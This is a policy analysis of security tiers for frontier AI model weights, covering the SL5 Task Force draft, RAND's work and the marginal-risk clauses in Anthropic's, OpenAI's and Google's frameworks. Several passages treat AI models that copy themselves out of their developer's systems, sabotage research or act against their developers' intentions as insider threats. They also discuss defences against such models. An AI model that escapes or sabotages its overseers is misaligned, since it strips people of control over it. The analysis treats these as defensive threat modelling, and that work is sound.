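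### The case for starting early

Proponents of this view would rather a developer build SL5 too early than too late, because theft of the weights is permanent. Building it a year early wastes some money, but building it a year late does nothing to protect a model that a state has already copied.

The argument also depends on what states would want. Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a developer close to automating AI research. They expect a model's value then to come more from speeding up the company's own research than from serving customers. A state that stole the model could use it the same way. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart predicted that such models would be among the most valuable resources on earth.

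People who hold the uplift view can accept that security must stop states from stealing such a model, and that the strongest states would probably give the theft top priority. Their disagreement is about timing, because they want evidence of the capability before the developer pays for the security.

The dates leave little time to wait for evidence. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation that it will have automated researchers by 2028. They also cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in January 2026 that AI might be one or two years from building its successor by itself. The Task Force aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. If Amodei's shorter estimate is right, AI will be able to build its successor at least a year before SL5 is possible. The Institute for Security and Technology, which houses the project, says on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*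 that the capability will likely come before the security on the default path.

Meanwhile, companies are building data centres to other designs. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, put the largest US technology companies' spending on computing clusters at about $670 billion for 2026. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, says the new centres are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. Rebuilding them later could be slow, and a hostile state might make it slower by delaying parts when developers most needed them. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a prediction that China would delay shipments of parts such as generators and transformers if it thought the United States was close to superintelligence.

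Nevo gives two reasons to doubt that companies will prepare enough on their own. First, a company bears only part of the damage from a break-in. If a foreign state hides a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the company's peacetime profits do not suffer. Second, a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that do not.

### Needing SL5 and being able to reach it

Nevo and the Task Force argue that developers should be able to reach SL5 quickly once a model needs it, not that today's models need it. Nevo wants the tools to exist "even if not all tools will necessarily be deployed immediately". The Task Force wants a developer to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

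Anyone who claims that a particular model needs SL5 must show that a state would mount an OC5 operation to steal it, and that the model would make that state, or someone the state passed it to, much more dangerous. The argument for preparing SL5 requires only a fair chance that such a model will arrive before a developer starting from nothing could build SL5. Someone can therefore think that SL3 was enough for Claude Opus 4 and still want work on SL5 to start.

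Preparation alone does not support premise 4, the claim that the weights will not reach anyone they would make dangerous. A developer with finished plans for SL5 and a working system at SL3 can claim only SL3. It can still claim only SL3 during the six months it takes to switch, so it has to decide to switch at least six months before training produces a version of the model worth stealing with an OC5 operation. Nevo also proposes small pilot facilities that could run models but not train them. A model could be moved to one of these if its importance became clear only after training.

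How much preparation is worth depends on the chance of needing it. Suppose preparation costs $30 billion, and there is a one-in-five chance that, without it, a developer will have a model that needs SL5 before it can provide SL5. Preparing pays for itself if being unprepared would cost more than $150 billion. Thirty billion dollars is a very large sum for security, but it is less than 5 per cent of the spending on clusters that Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect this year.

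The harm from being unprepared depends on what the developer would do. It could put the weights in offline storage, where they are much easier to guard than on thousands of working chips, and wait two or three years for a secure building. The main harm would then be the delay. If the developer ran the model anyway, the harm would include theft by a state. The case for early preparation is therefore strongest if developers are unlikely to wait, and Nevo's point about competition is a reason to expect that they won't.

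### What the draft standard contains

The Task Force's draft takes RAND's description of an OC5 operation as its threat model. Besides weights, the draft covers research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, the data that goes into a model, and the answers that come out. Under the draft, the developer must keep all of these secret, unaltered and available. Premise 4 concerns only secrecy, so the draft requires more than the safety argument does.

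The authors treat an AI model that tries to copy itself out or sabotage research as a kind of insider. They expect the defences against states to guard against much of this, and leave measures aimed specifically at such models to later versions.

The draft builds on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many of these controls have blanks for each organisation to fill in. For example, one requires two people to approve certain actions, which the organisation defines. The draft keeps NIST's wording and adds guidance. For this control, the guidance is that the actions should include operations on the protected models and their encryption keys. Organisations that already use the catalogue can see at once what is new.

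This first version covers only measures with long lead times, such as buildings, hardware and vetting programmes. Later versions will add the controls of Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's baseline for cloud systems that hold secret information. A company that met every requirement in the current draft would therefore still fall short of SL5.

The developer trains and uses its most capable models on a network with no connection to the outside world, which protects against remote intruders. The network contains "weight enclaves", which hold the weights and anything that needs direct access to them. Only tested and signed code may run in the enclaves, but researchers can try out new code elsewhere on the network, so a compromised experiment does not immediately expose the weights.

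Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how much data can leave per second. This protects the weights even if nobody notices an attempted theft, because weights are huge and most useful answers are small. The draft tells each developer to choose its own figure to suit its model. The table shows the trade-off for a one-terabyte model, assuming four bytes of text per token.

| Outgoing limit | Time to send one terabyte | Text the limit allows |
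|---|---|---|
| 4 megabytes a second | 3 days | 1,000,000 tokens a second |
| 400 kilobytes a second | 29 days | 100,000 tokens a second |
| 32 kilobytes a second | 1 year | 8,000 tokens a second |
| 4 kilobytes a second | 8 years | 1,000 tokens a second |

A rate of 8,000 tokens a second is enough for 160 people at once if each answer arrives at 50 tokens a second. A research team could manage with that if most of its work stayed inside the enclave. The authors suggest sending out only summaries of results, or high-level plans that weaker models outside can carry out.

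**Buildings and chips.** The isolated network sits in rooms built to a subset of the US rules for places that hold intelligence secrets. Continuous walls, double sets of doors and shielding against the signals that electronic equipment gives off protect the rooms from nearby intruders and eavesdroppers. The chips must keep the weights unreadable to the rest of the computer, so that controlling the computer is not enough to get the model. Chipmakers have to include such features before a design goes to manufacture, so the authors want developers to negotiate with them years ahead. Current commercial chips have only some of these features.

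**Staff and suppliers.** The draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Everyone fills in a detailed background form modelled on the US government's, and people at the top two levels are also interviewed. At least two people with top-level clearance must be present in the protected rooms. These rules protect against recruits whom a state has planted, bribed or threatened, and against anyone acting alone. The developer also inspects equipment for tampering and, where it can, avoids depending on one supplier. Each encrypted link between sites passes through devices from two makers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

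### What the authors have not settled

Thiergart and colleagues list three main open questions. A private company may be unable to vet staff well enough against a hostile state without government help. Developers may not find a reliable way to detect incoming data designed to corrupt a model. It is also unclear whether long-distance links can be secured against the strongest states.

Each enclave must sit in one building, and large transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted storage devices. Developers that train a model across several sites exchange large amounts of data between them during training. The authors accept that such training may be infeasible under their rules, and ask for evidence or ideas that would change that.

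An official body checks the construction of government rooms of this kind, but the draft lets the company's own security chief certify them. In an appendix, the authors also ask whether that gives meaningful assurance. The answer matters to a developer that wants to cite SL5 in a safety argument, because a regulator would have only the company's word that the rooms meet the rules.

### Whether SL5 is possible yet

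In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that developers would need help from the national security community to achieve it. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* reports that some experts similarly think commercial products and standard practice cannot currently defend internet-connected systems against states.

RAND's later work partly changes this. In August 2026, RAND concluded that developers could build SL5 facilities for inference (running a finished model) with proven technology. The design uses devices that pass data in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that the most critical components behave as intended. The parts exist, but RAND recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next step, and nobody has yet shown that a finished facility stops an OC5 operation.

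These facilities would also be hard to use because they have limited connectivity, fixed software and tight restrictions on who may enter. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A state could still steal the weights from the training cluster before the developer moved them to the safer building, so a protected inference site supports premise 4 only if the training site was protected too.

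Nevo agrees that a highly secure data centre is unlikely without government support. He proposes a feasibility study, then the pilot facilities, then full-scale centres that the government would own and run with private partners. He puts the funding for the full-scale centres at tens of billions of dollars. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise says that companies may need help from their country's intelligence and security agencies at the high end of SL4 and at SL5.

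The US government is not organised to give that help. According to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), no federal agency is responsible for leading the response when someone targets data centres. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that the government should take responsibility for the security of leading AI developers instead of leaving it to private business decisions.

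NIST published voluntary draft guidance on AI data centres in 2026. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that the draft covers the computing environment and leaves buildings, supply chains and personnel to a related initiative. The Task Force says developers must start on those areas first.

### The cost to research and to customers

Thiergart herself said in her 2025 talk that the government's usual methods would not suit AI companies. Official clearances take too long, and dividing information among staff as strictly as secret programmes do would make research prohibitively slow. Many of the companies' technical staff are not US citizens, and few engineers would agree to move to a remote desert data centre.

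The 2026 draft addresses some of this. Engineers can work from shielded offices in a city such as San Francisco, and private vetting replaces government clearances. Researchers can still run untested code outside the enclaves, but they cannot work interactively with code inside them. To examine a model's internals, they must write a program, have it tested and signed, and then send it in. A researcher who now tries twenty small changes in an afternoon would probably try far fewer.

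Nevo replies that having the option of SL5 does not in itself slow anyone down. This is mostly right for half-used shielded buildings or chips with extra features switched off, but less convincing for staff. A company cannot vet hundreds of people in a week, and a team that has never worked with signed code and two-person rules will be slow at first. To make a six-month switch credible, a developer would have to run part of its research under the strict rules beforehand, which would slow that research before the protection was needed.

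The burden on customers is harder to avoid. The public cannot reach any part of the Task Force's network, and Thiergart asked in 2025 whether a developer could keep serving a model at all under SL5. RAND's 2024 benchmark exempted production use from isolation, because commercial models must be available online. But premise 2 of the safety argument is that the developer offers the model through its servers. A public service needs the weights in production use, and a popular one has to send out a lot of text. A company sending out a million tokens a second would need a cap near the one in the table's top row, which delays a theft by only days.

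Thiergart and colleagues partly answer this, since they expect the most valuable models to be used mostly inside the company. A developer could keep its best research model in an enclave and sell access to a weaker one. That would protect the model a state most wants, but the closed-deployment argument would then be about the weaker model, whose weights would still need some other protection.

### Whether the measures would work or anyone would adopt them

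Experience in high-security work suggests a more pessimistic objection. A model in daily use is much harder to protect than a file in a vault, and a state that made theft a top intelligence priority might well succeed within two years even against all of RAND's measures. Companies would also refuse the measures that matter most, such as full isolation and control of suppliers. Typically, an organisation asks for a very high level of assurance, learns what that would require, then adopts something much weaker and calls it equivalent. On this view, effort would be better spent limiting the damage after a theft.

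RAND's experts disagreed about whether anything could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, so doubts about whether the measures suffice are hard to dismiss. But measures that fall short of SL5 can still prevent thefts. If they reduced the chance that a top-priority operation succeeds within two years from 90 to 50 per cent, Premise 4 would still be as likely false as true, but nearly half of the expected thefts would not happen. Strong security also forces a state to use one of the few OC5 operations it can run, whereas one of its hundred or more OC4 operations would be enough against a weaker target.

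Tests could settle part of the dispute. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems with the methods of a strong state, including attempts that start from an employee's credentials. If a system withstood several years of this, its developer would have evidence about *p*, the chance of theft, that RAND's expert scores cannot provide. Repeated break-ins would show that the pessimists were right before anyone relied on the system.

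The evidence so far favours the pessimists about adoption. The security chief of OpenAI and a deputy security chief at Anthropic contributed to the Task Force's draft, though it includes a disclaimer that contributors do not necessarily endorse it. But Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that security reviews now put both companies at or just below SL3. Self-certification would also make it easy for a company to call a weaker system SL5. An outside body that could refuse certification would help with that, but it could not make a company apply.

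Protecting the weights also has limits. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that algorithmic insights, unlike weights, can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A state may therefore obtain the insights even if it cannot reach the weights. If the state's developers catch up without any theft, the weights are worth much less to it. Thiergart answers that, in that case, two rivals at the same level would have strong reasons to sabotage each other. This is a good reason to protect data centres, but it does not support a premise about stolen weights.

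### Safety arguments without SL5

If a model's required tier is OC5 and the developer has no system that stops OC5 operations, Premise 4 has no support, and better filters cannot replace it. The developer can still try to show that the harm would be small even after a theft. A cautious analyst would set the state's *p* to 1, so that the risk from the state equals its uplift, and add the uplift of everyone its copy might reach. If those figures are small, the model is acceptable whether or not the state steals it. For a model that could automate AI research, the state's own uplift is unlikely to be small.

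A developer might instead argue that the deployment is safe for a limited time. If a state has a 20 per cent chance of stealing the weights each year, the chance of theft is 36 per cent over two years and 67 per cent over five. Two years is useful if others use the time to reduce the harm a theft could cause, for example by fixing the software flaws that the model could find. RAND's 2024 report describes planning for harm after a theft as an important part of AI security but doesn't cover it. Such planning lowers *u*, the uplift, and has to begin before the theft, since the developer may not learn of a theft until someone uses the model.

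The developer could also delay training, remove the dangerous capability, or keep the weights offline until an SL5 facility is ready. If it rejects all of these and runs the model anyway, it no longer has a deployment-specific safety argument and needs another justification. For example, it might claim that a less careful developer is about to build an equally dangerous model, so holding this one back would prevent little harm.

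## The view that the required tier depends on what other developers do

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, arguing that one careful company can do little about a collective action problem that involves a whole industry. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

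Suppose a company slows its work for two years to build security that can stop a state. Meanwhile, an equally capable model is free to download or sits on a rival's poorly guarded servers, so the state can get the capability without attacking the first company. That company has sacrificed a lot of progress, and the world is hardly safer. On this view, the required tier depends on which other models an attacker could get, as well as on what the developer's own model can do.

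### The 2026 rewrite

Under its earlier policy, Anthropic committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, and implied that it would stop training and deploying models if it could not. Anthropic explained in its announcement why it dropped this commitment. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests it can run, so it can no longer show that the risk is low, but those tests do not show that the risk is high either. Laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Evidence this uncertain is a poor basis for asking other companies to act, and the US federal government had shown little interest in safety rules. Anthropic also doubted that one company could meet the highest requirements alone, and cited RAND's 2024 judgement on SL5.

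The new policy sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks the whole industry must do to keep catastrophic risk low. On security, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It recommends a much stricter standard, roughly SL4, to the industry for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, but does not promise to reach SL4 itself. Its own plan for models that could automate AI research includes research into unconventional ways of stopping the best-resourced attackers.

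Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), point out that Anthropic's earlier commitments always allowed exceptions. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". From the second version of the policy, it could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. Under version 3.0, Anthropic starts from weaker safeguards instead of strong ones, and will strengthen them if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead.

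The July 2026 version specifies those cases for models that can automate AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies in an ordinary race, where several companies are close together and some are careless, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

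Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, describes the security problem more bluntly in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he speaks only for himself. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would cross thresholds that most people took to require protection against state attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or doing something about as slow. He also describes enormous pressure to find that models were still below the thresholds, because the opposite finding would have forced the company to stop. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but the pressure is a reason to be wary of capability claims under any policy that penalizes a company for reporting that its models are dangerous.

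### Actors inside a safety regime

At the policy's threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic would calibrate security to the strongest plausible attackers "not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime". The required security would therefore depend partly on whether other developers were bound by such a regime, because actors inside it would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights.

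Anthropic does not explain the reasoning, but the formula for added risk suggests it. Suppose a regulator makes every developer prove that a model is safe before using it. A company that stole a rival's weights would have to pass the same test before running them, so the theft might bring it profit but would not make it much more dangerous, which means its uplift, *u*, would be small. It would also have to guard the stolen copy to the regulator's standard, so the copy would be less likely to reach anyone else.

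This depends on the regime catching members who cheat. A company willing to steal weights in secret may also be willing to run them in secret, and the policy does not say what makes a regime credible. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* summarises Karnofsky's view that the AI race is not a coordination problem, because too many participants want to race. If he is right, promises between companies are unlikely to be enough, and someone would have to force the companies to join the regime and inspect what they do.

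No such regime covers the strongest states today. Read literally, the clause therefore means that developers should keep states capable of OC5 operations from stealing a model that automates AI research. Yet the same passage puts the necessary security at roughly SL4, one level lower. The gap would make sense if Anthropic expected no state to give the theft top priority, but the draft SL5 standard predicts that such models will be what states most want to steal.

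Good and bad behaviour by rivals can both lower the required tier. Rivals inside a credible regime are not threats, and there is little left to protect once a rival publishes equally capable weights. A developer's own security matters most when the developer is well ahead and potential thieves are accountable to no one.

### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The "Marginal risk" section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may adjust the safeguards it requires for a dangerous capability if another developer releases a system that has the capability but lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". The section doesn't mention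 stolen weights, but the framework counts security controls among OpenAI's safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company continues to use the *Preparedness Framework* alongside it.

Since 2025, Google DeepMind has presented its recommended security levels for model weights as the minimum for the whole field (Google DeepMind 2025). In the April 2026 framework, Google adds that some precautions protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". A model that reaches a dangerous threshold can go ahead if its weights have the recommended security, or if Google otherwise judges the security adequate, for example because it matches or exceeds that of other models with similar capabilities or risks. Google applies similar reasoning to its filters, arguing that if comparable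 public models have few safeguards, releasing one more probably adds little risk.

Whether a company must exceed a rival's security or only match it could matter a great deal. Suppose two companies both have SL3 security and one drops to SL2. Google's wording would let the second company drop to SL2 as well and still call its security adequate, while OpenAI's would require it to stay somewhat better than the first. Neither clause sets a minimum level of security, though OpenAI's condition about overall risk might have that effect.

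All these comparisons require knowledge of other companies' security, which they have good reason to keep secret. Karnofsky says it is very hard for Anthropic to know what precautions its competitors take, or even how capable their unreleased models are. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. The comparison is much easier with an open-weight model, because everybody knows its weights are unprotected.

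### A closed model and an open one some months behind

Take the extremist group from the earlier example, with a 0.1 per cent chance of carrying out an attack in a year without a dangerous model and a 2.1 per cent chance with one. A developer releases a closed model that is dangerous in this way. Some months later an equally dangerous open-weight model appears, and the group downloads it. Until then the group can get the capability only by stealing the closed model, with a 50 per cent chance of success under SL2 and 5 per cent under SL3. For simplicity, assume that any theft happens on the day of release. Over the two years after release, the group's chance of carrying out an attack is then roughly:

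| Months until the open model catches up | Chance of attack under SL2 | Chance of attack under SL3 | Percentage points that SL3 removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2.20% | 0.40% | 1.80 |
| 12 | 3.20% | 2.30% | 0.90 |
| 6 | 3.70% | 3.25% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 4.03% | 3.88% | 0.15 |
| 0 | 4.20% | 4.20% | 0 |

The benefit of keeping the group out shrinks in proportion as the gap narrows. If security cost the same in every row, a developer could reasonably pay for SL3 in the top row and hesitate near the bottom. But the total danger is greatest at the bottom, where the closed model's security makes no difference.

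The blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open-weight model and have been for several years. With a six-month lead, SL3 would remove 0.45 points, a quarter of what it would remove if no open model caught up within the two years. The estimate is rough and covers AI capability in general, so the gap in biology or hacking could be longer or shorter. A thief who stole an unreleased model would also get a longer lead than a comparison of released models suggests.

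Safeguards built into the open model would probably not change these figures much, because people who have the model can remove them. The talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* describes a quick search of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, that found some 7,000 models whose safeguards users had deliberately removed. The practice is therefore common, though the search doesn't show how many of those models could help with a serious weapon.

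Six months can also be more useful than the table implies. *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that a closed frontier gives society six months to prepare for what open models will do next. In that time, public-health agencies could stock treatments, or software companies could fix flaws that the new model finds. If somebody steals the model on the first day, attackers can use it during those same six months.

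A poorly guarded rival model weakens the case for security less than an open one does, because the attacker still has to steal it. Suppose a state has an 80 per cent chance of stealing the rival's model, and a developer with an equally capable model cuts the state's chance of stealing that one from 50 to 5 per cent. If the two attempts are independent, the state's chance of getting at least one model falls only from 90 to 81 per cent. If the state had only a 5 per cent chance of stealing the rival's model, the same improvement would cut its chance of getting at least one from about 53 to 10 per cent. Google's point about similar levels of protection is right in this case, because a company's security reduces the risk far more when its rivals have good security too.

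Open models may weaken the case for stopping terrorists well before they weaken the case for stopping states. Once an open model can guide a novice through making a weapon, stealing a better model may add little to what a terrorist group can do. But even with the open model, a state that wants to lead in AI can still gain six months on its competitors by stealing the closed one, and it can steal the next closed model too.

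### Adding little risk and being safe

When an equally capable open-weight model exists, a developer can conclude that its own model does not significantly raise the likelihood of the harm, even if thieves get its weights. This is because would-be attackers could cause the harm with the open model instead, which makes premise 1 false. Premise 4, that nobody dangerous will obtain the weights, is no more likely to be true than before. If a criminal group has a 50 per cent chance of stealing the weights, it still has that chance after a competitor publishes an equivalent model.

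This argument no longer depends on filters, monitoring or secure servers, so it would work equally well for a developer that published its weights. It may still be a good reason to release a model, especially one with large benefits, but it supports only the claim that the model adds little risk.

A developer arguing that a deployment is safe has to show that the risk is acceptably low with the model in use. In the last row of the table, the closed model adds nothing to the risk, yet the group has a 4.2 per cent chance of carrying out an attack, compared with 0.2 per cent if neither model existed. The developer cannot show that 4.2 per cent is acceptable by comparing itself with other developers.

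Capability thresholds and marginal-risk clauses use different baselines for uplift. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices in making biological weapons with the help they could get from the tools of 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic compares a model's help with that of the best AI models of 2023. These baselines are fixed, so a competitor's release does not make a model look less dangerous. The baseline in the marginal-risk clauses rises with every release. A company can find that its model has crossed a threshold, then argue that this matters little because other companies' models have crossed it too.

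If every company argues this way, no company takes responsibility for the combined risk. Suppose five companies hold equally dangerous models and a state has an independent 30 per cent chance of stealing each one. Its chance of getting at least one is 83 per cent. If any one company had no such model, the chance would still be 76 per cent, so each company can truthfully say that it adds only 7 percentage points.

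Anthropic's policy partly guards against this. Its regular risk reports must acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the company contributes little to the total. If Anthropic relies partly on a comparison with other developers while industry-wide risk is high, it must also describe how its precautions compare with theirs and what it has done to promote regulation. When the comparison plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors. These rules clearly separate claims about absolute risk from claims about Anthropic's contribution to it, but they still allow the company to proceed after acknowledging that the risk is high.

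### GovAI's assessment and the critics

Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite but came to view it more favourably. They accept that the collective action problem is real, doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. If Anthropic had left the promise in its policy and relied on the escape clause, it would have had an incentive to call its marginal risk small even when it was not. They also value the new reports, which cover models the company uses only internally.

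They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning to governments. They think a report that admits unacceptable risk and justifies deployment anyway will not get the same reaction. They fear that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. They also suggest that Anthropic could have made more promises that do not depend on competitors, such as minimum spending on its safety goals, and that by its own reasoning it should push harder for regulation.

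Other critics see a broken promise. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The commenter argues that if the promise had depended on competitors, the policy could have said so directly. Another points to the financial interests of the people who made the change. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

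Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had included an exception for careless competitors, though he accepts that the company is responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself. He adds that risk reports will be more honest if finding danger does not automatically force the company to stop.

One LessWrong commenter objects that Anthropic treats the lack of political will as a fact it must adapt to, when AI companies could help create that will by saying publicly that a pause is possible and desirable. Karnofsky expects that in today's climate a company that paused alone would look alarmist and encourage its rivals, and that the leader of a race is more credible when it proposes a draw. He thinks a pause by one company could be right in other circumstances, but he doesn't trust anyone to define them in advance. No leading developer has tested either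 prediction by pausing long enough to see how rivals and governments respond.

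## Which tier each dangerous capability calls for

The leading developers publish lists of dangerous capabilities and attach security requirements to them. The matching rule also sets a security tier for each capability. When a company requires less than the rule does, the reason is usually an assumption about who would try to steal the weights or how much harm a successful theft would cause.

The companies state their requirements in different ways. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic describes the argument a developer should be able to make and the actors it must cover, then estimates the security this would take. Anthropic recommends this to the whole industry but does not promise to meet the recommendations alone. Google sets a RAND security level as the goal for most of its capability levels. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical, and requires security controls that meet its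 own "High" standard for a model that reaches High. When OpenAI last updated its framework, in April 2025, it had no standard for Critical models and promised to halt development of any such model until it had one.

The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires each signatory to say which attackers it intends to stop. These must include outsiders without state backing, insiders, and any others the company expects given what its models can do. The code does not specify which attackers each capability calls for, so a company has to plan for states only if it expects them to attack. The code also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are free to download. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary under the code, lists protections for unreleased weights that include encryption,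 approval by more than one person and detailed logging.

| Capability | Matching rule | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Google, version 3.1 | OpenAI, version 2 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping novices make known chemical or biological weapons | OC3, so SL3 | Precautions against "opportunistic theft" | SL2+ | High standard | Non-state outsiders, insiders, others the company expects |
| Helping well-resourced teams make novel ones | OC4, so SL4 | Roughly SL4 | No separate level | Halt until a Critical standard exists | Same |
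| Offensive cyber operations | OC3, so SL3; OC4 and SL4 once the model can attack hardened systems alone | No row | SL2+ | High standard, then halt until a Critical standard exists | Same |
| Automating AI research | OC4 and SL4 for a large speed-up; OC5 and SL5 for full automation | Roughly SL4 | SL3 for a speed-up, SL4 for full automation | High standard, then halt until a Critical standard exists | Same |
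| Acting against its developers' intentions | At least SL3, with limits on the model itself | An argument that the model will not commit sabotage; no security level | "Adequate" security; no set level | Safeguards against misalignment, for some High or Critical models | Same; insiders include models that copy themselves out |

### Known chemical and biological weapons

The case of Claude Opus 4 gave OC3 for this capability, because the model might help well-resourced terrorist organisations. SL3 follows.

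Anthropic now recommends a weaker standard to the industry. Its threshold is close to the one from 2025 but leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer whose model reaches it should have a strong argument that neither using the product nor stealing the weights will make individuals and "relatively small teams" significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects the argument about theft to require precautions against "opportunistic theft", and its one example is central control over third-party applications and software updates.

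RAND uses the word "opportunistic" for OC2, the tier that SL2 is meant to stop. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the ASL-2 Security Standard was likewise supposed to stop most opportunistic attackers, but a model with this capability required ASL-3. So the precaution that Anthropic now recommends to everyone sounds like the standard it considered too weak for the same capability a year earlier. Anthropic plans to keep or improve its own ASL-3 protections, so in practice the gap concerns other companies.

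The recommended argument also covers more attackers than the recommended precaution would stop. A team of ten is relatively small, and ten experienced professionals with several months and a million dollars can mount an OC3 operation. A developer that had guarded only against opportunists could not truthfully argue that no such team would become more dangerous by stealing the weights.

The best defence of Anthropic's choice is that no such team may exist. A terrorist group with a million dollars could instead equip a laboratory or recruit a biologist, neither of which would require months of hacking that might fail or alert the police. It could also look for a jailbreak, which costs much less. In the toy example, the extremist group had a 50 per cent chance of stealing the weights under SL2 if it tried. With an uplift of 2 percentage points and a limit of 0.1 points on added risk, SL2 is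 enough if the chance that the group tries is below one in ten.

Google uses similar reasoning to recommend SL2+, but asks for more security measures than Anthropic's example does. The extra measures could include background checks, simulated attacks by teams imitating well-resourced adversaries, and staff who hunt for intruders around the clock. These would help if Google has underestimated the attackers.

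The defence is weaker if terrorists can buy the weights. A criminal gang with OC3 skills might steal a model to extort the developer, then sell a copy when the developer refuses to pay. The terrorists would then have the weights without needing hackers of their own, even if the gang had no interest in biology. A developer that chooses SL2 therefore has to believe both that terrorists will not mount an OC3 operation and that nobody who does will sell to them. It would have little evidence for either belief, so SL3 is the safer choice for a company that can afford it.

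If police found a terrorist organisation paying hackers to break into AI companies, SL2 would no longer be enough. If beginners with the model's help still failed at the practical laboratory work, the capability claim would be false and would not justify any special security. The tests of Opus 4 measured written plans, so they do not show whether beginners would succeed in the laboratory.

### Novel weapons and well-resourced teams

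A model that helps make a weapon nobody has made before is useful to people who already have scientists. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programmes. The model would let this team design, test, produce and release a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19, without the world-class specialist it would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic supposes there are only hundreds of such specialists.

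In 2025 Anthropic set its threshold at substantial help for "moderately resourced state programs", which directly implied a need for security against states. The team described in the 2026 version could work for a state, but it could also belong to a rich extremist group. If only non-state groups would benefit, the required tier would be OC3, so the recommendation of roughly SL4 depends on including some state programmes.

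Some states belong on the list. A country that already employs several of the specialists would gain less from the model, so the dangerous states are those with capable hackers and no such specialists. A country doesn't need a rich economy to have good hackers. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations. A state like that can mount an OC4 operation, which RAND budgets at up to $10 million, so the matching rule gives SL4.

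A defender of weaker security could reply that even a state with the model would rarely use it this way, because a contagious weapon is hard to aim and could kill the state's own people. If that risk nearly always deters governments, the state's own uplift, *u*, is small. The state would then matter mainly because its copy might leak to people with less to lose. In the earlier example, a leak of one state copy in ten was enough by itself to raise the required tier from OC3 to OC4.

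OC5 is harder to justify for this capability. The strongest states have most of the specialists, and stealing the model would take up one of their few top-priority operations. An exception would be a strong state that had secretly decided to build a new biological weapon and needed help designing it. Anthropic allows for this case by saying that the right level depends on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible system of governance.

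Google publishes no separate level for novel weapons. It recommends SL2+ on the assumption that the people the model helps are unlikely to carry out an OC3 theft. That assumption would not hold for a state laboratory, so a model that exceeded Google's existing level by a wide margin would need a new analysis and probably a higher recommendation than SL2+.

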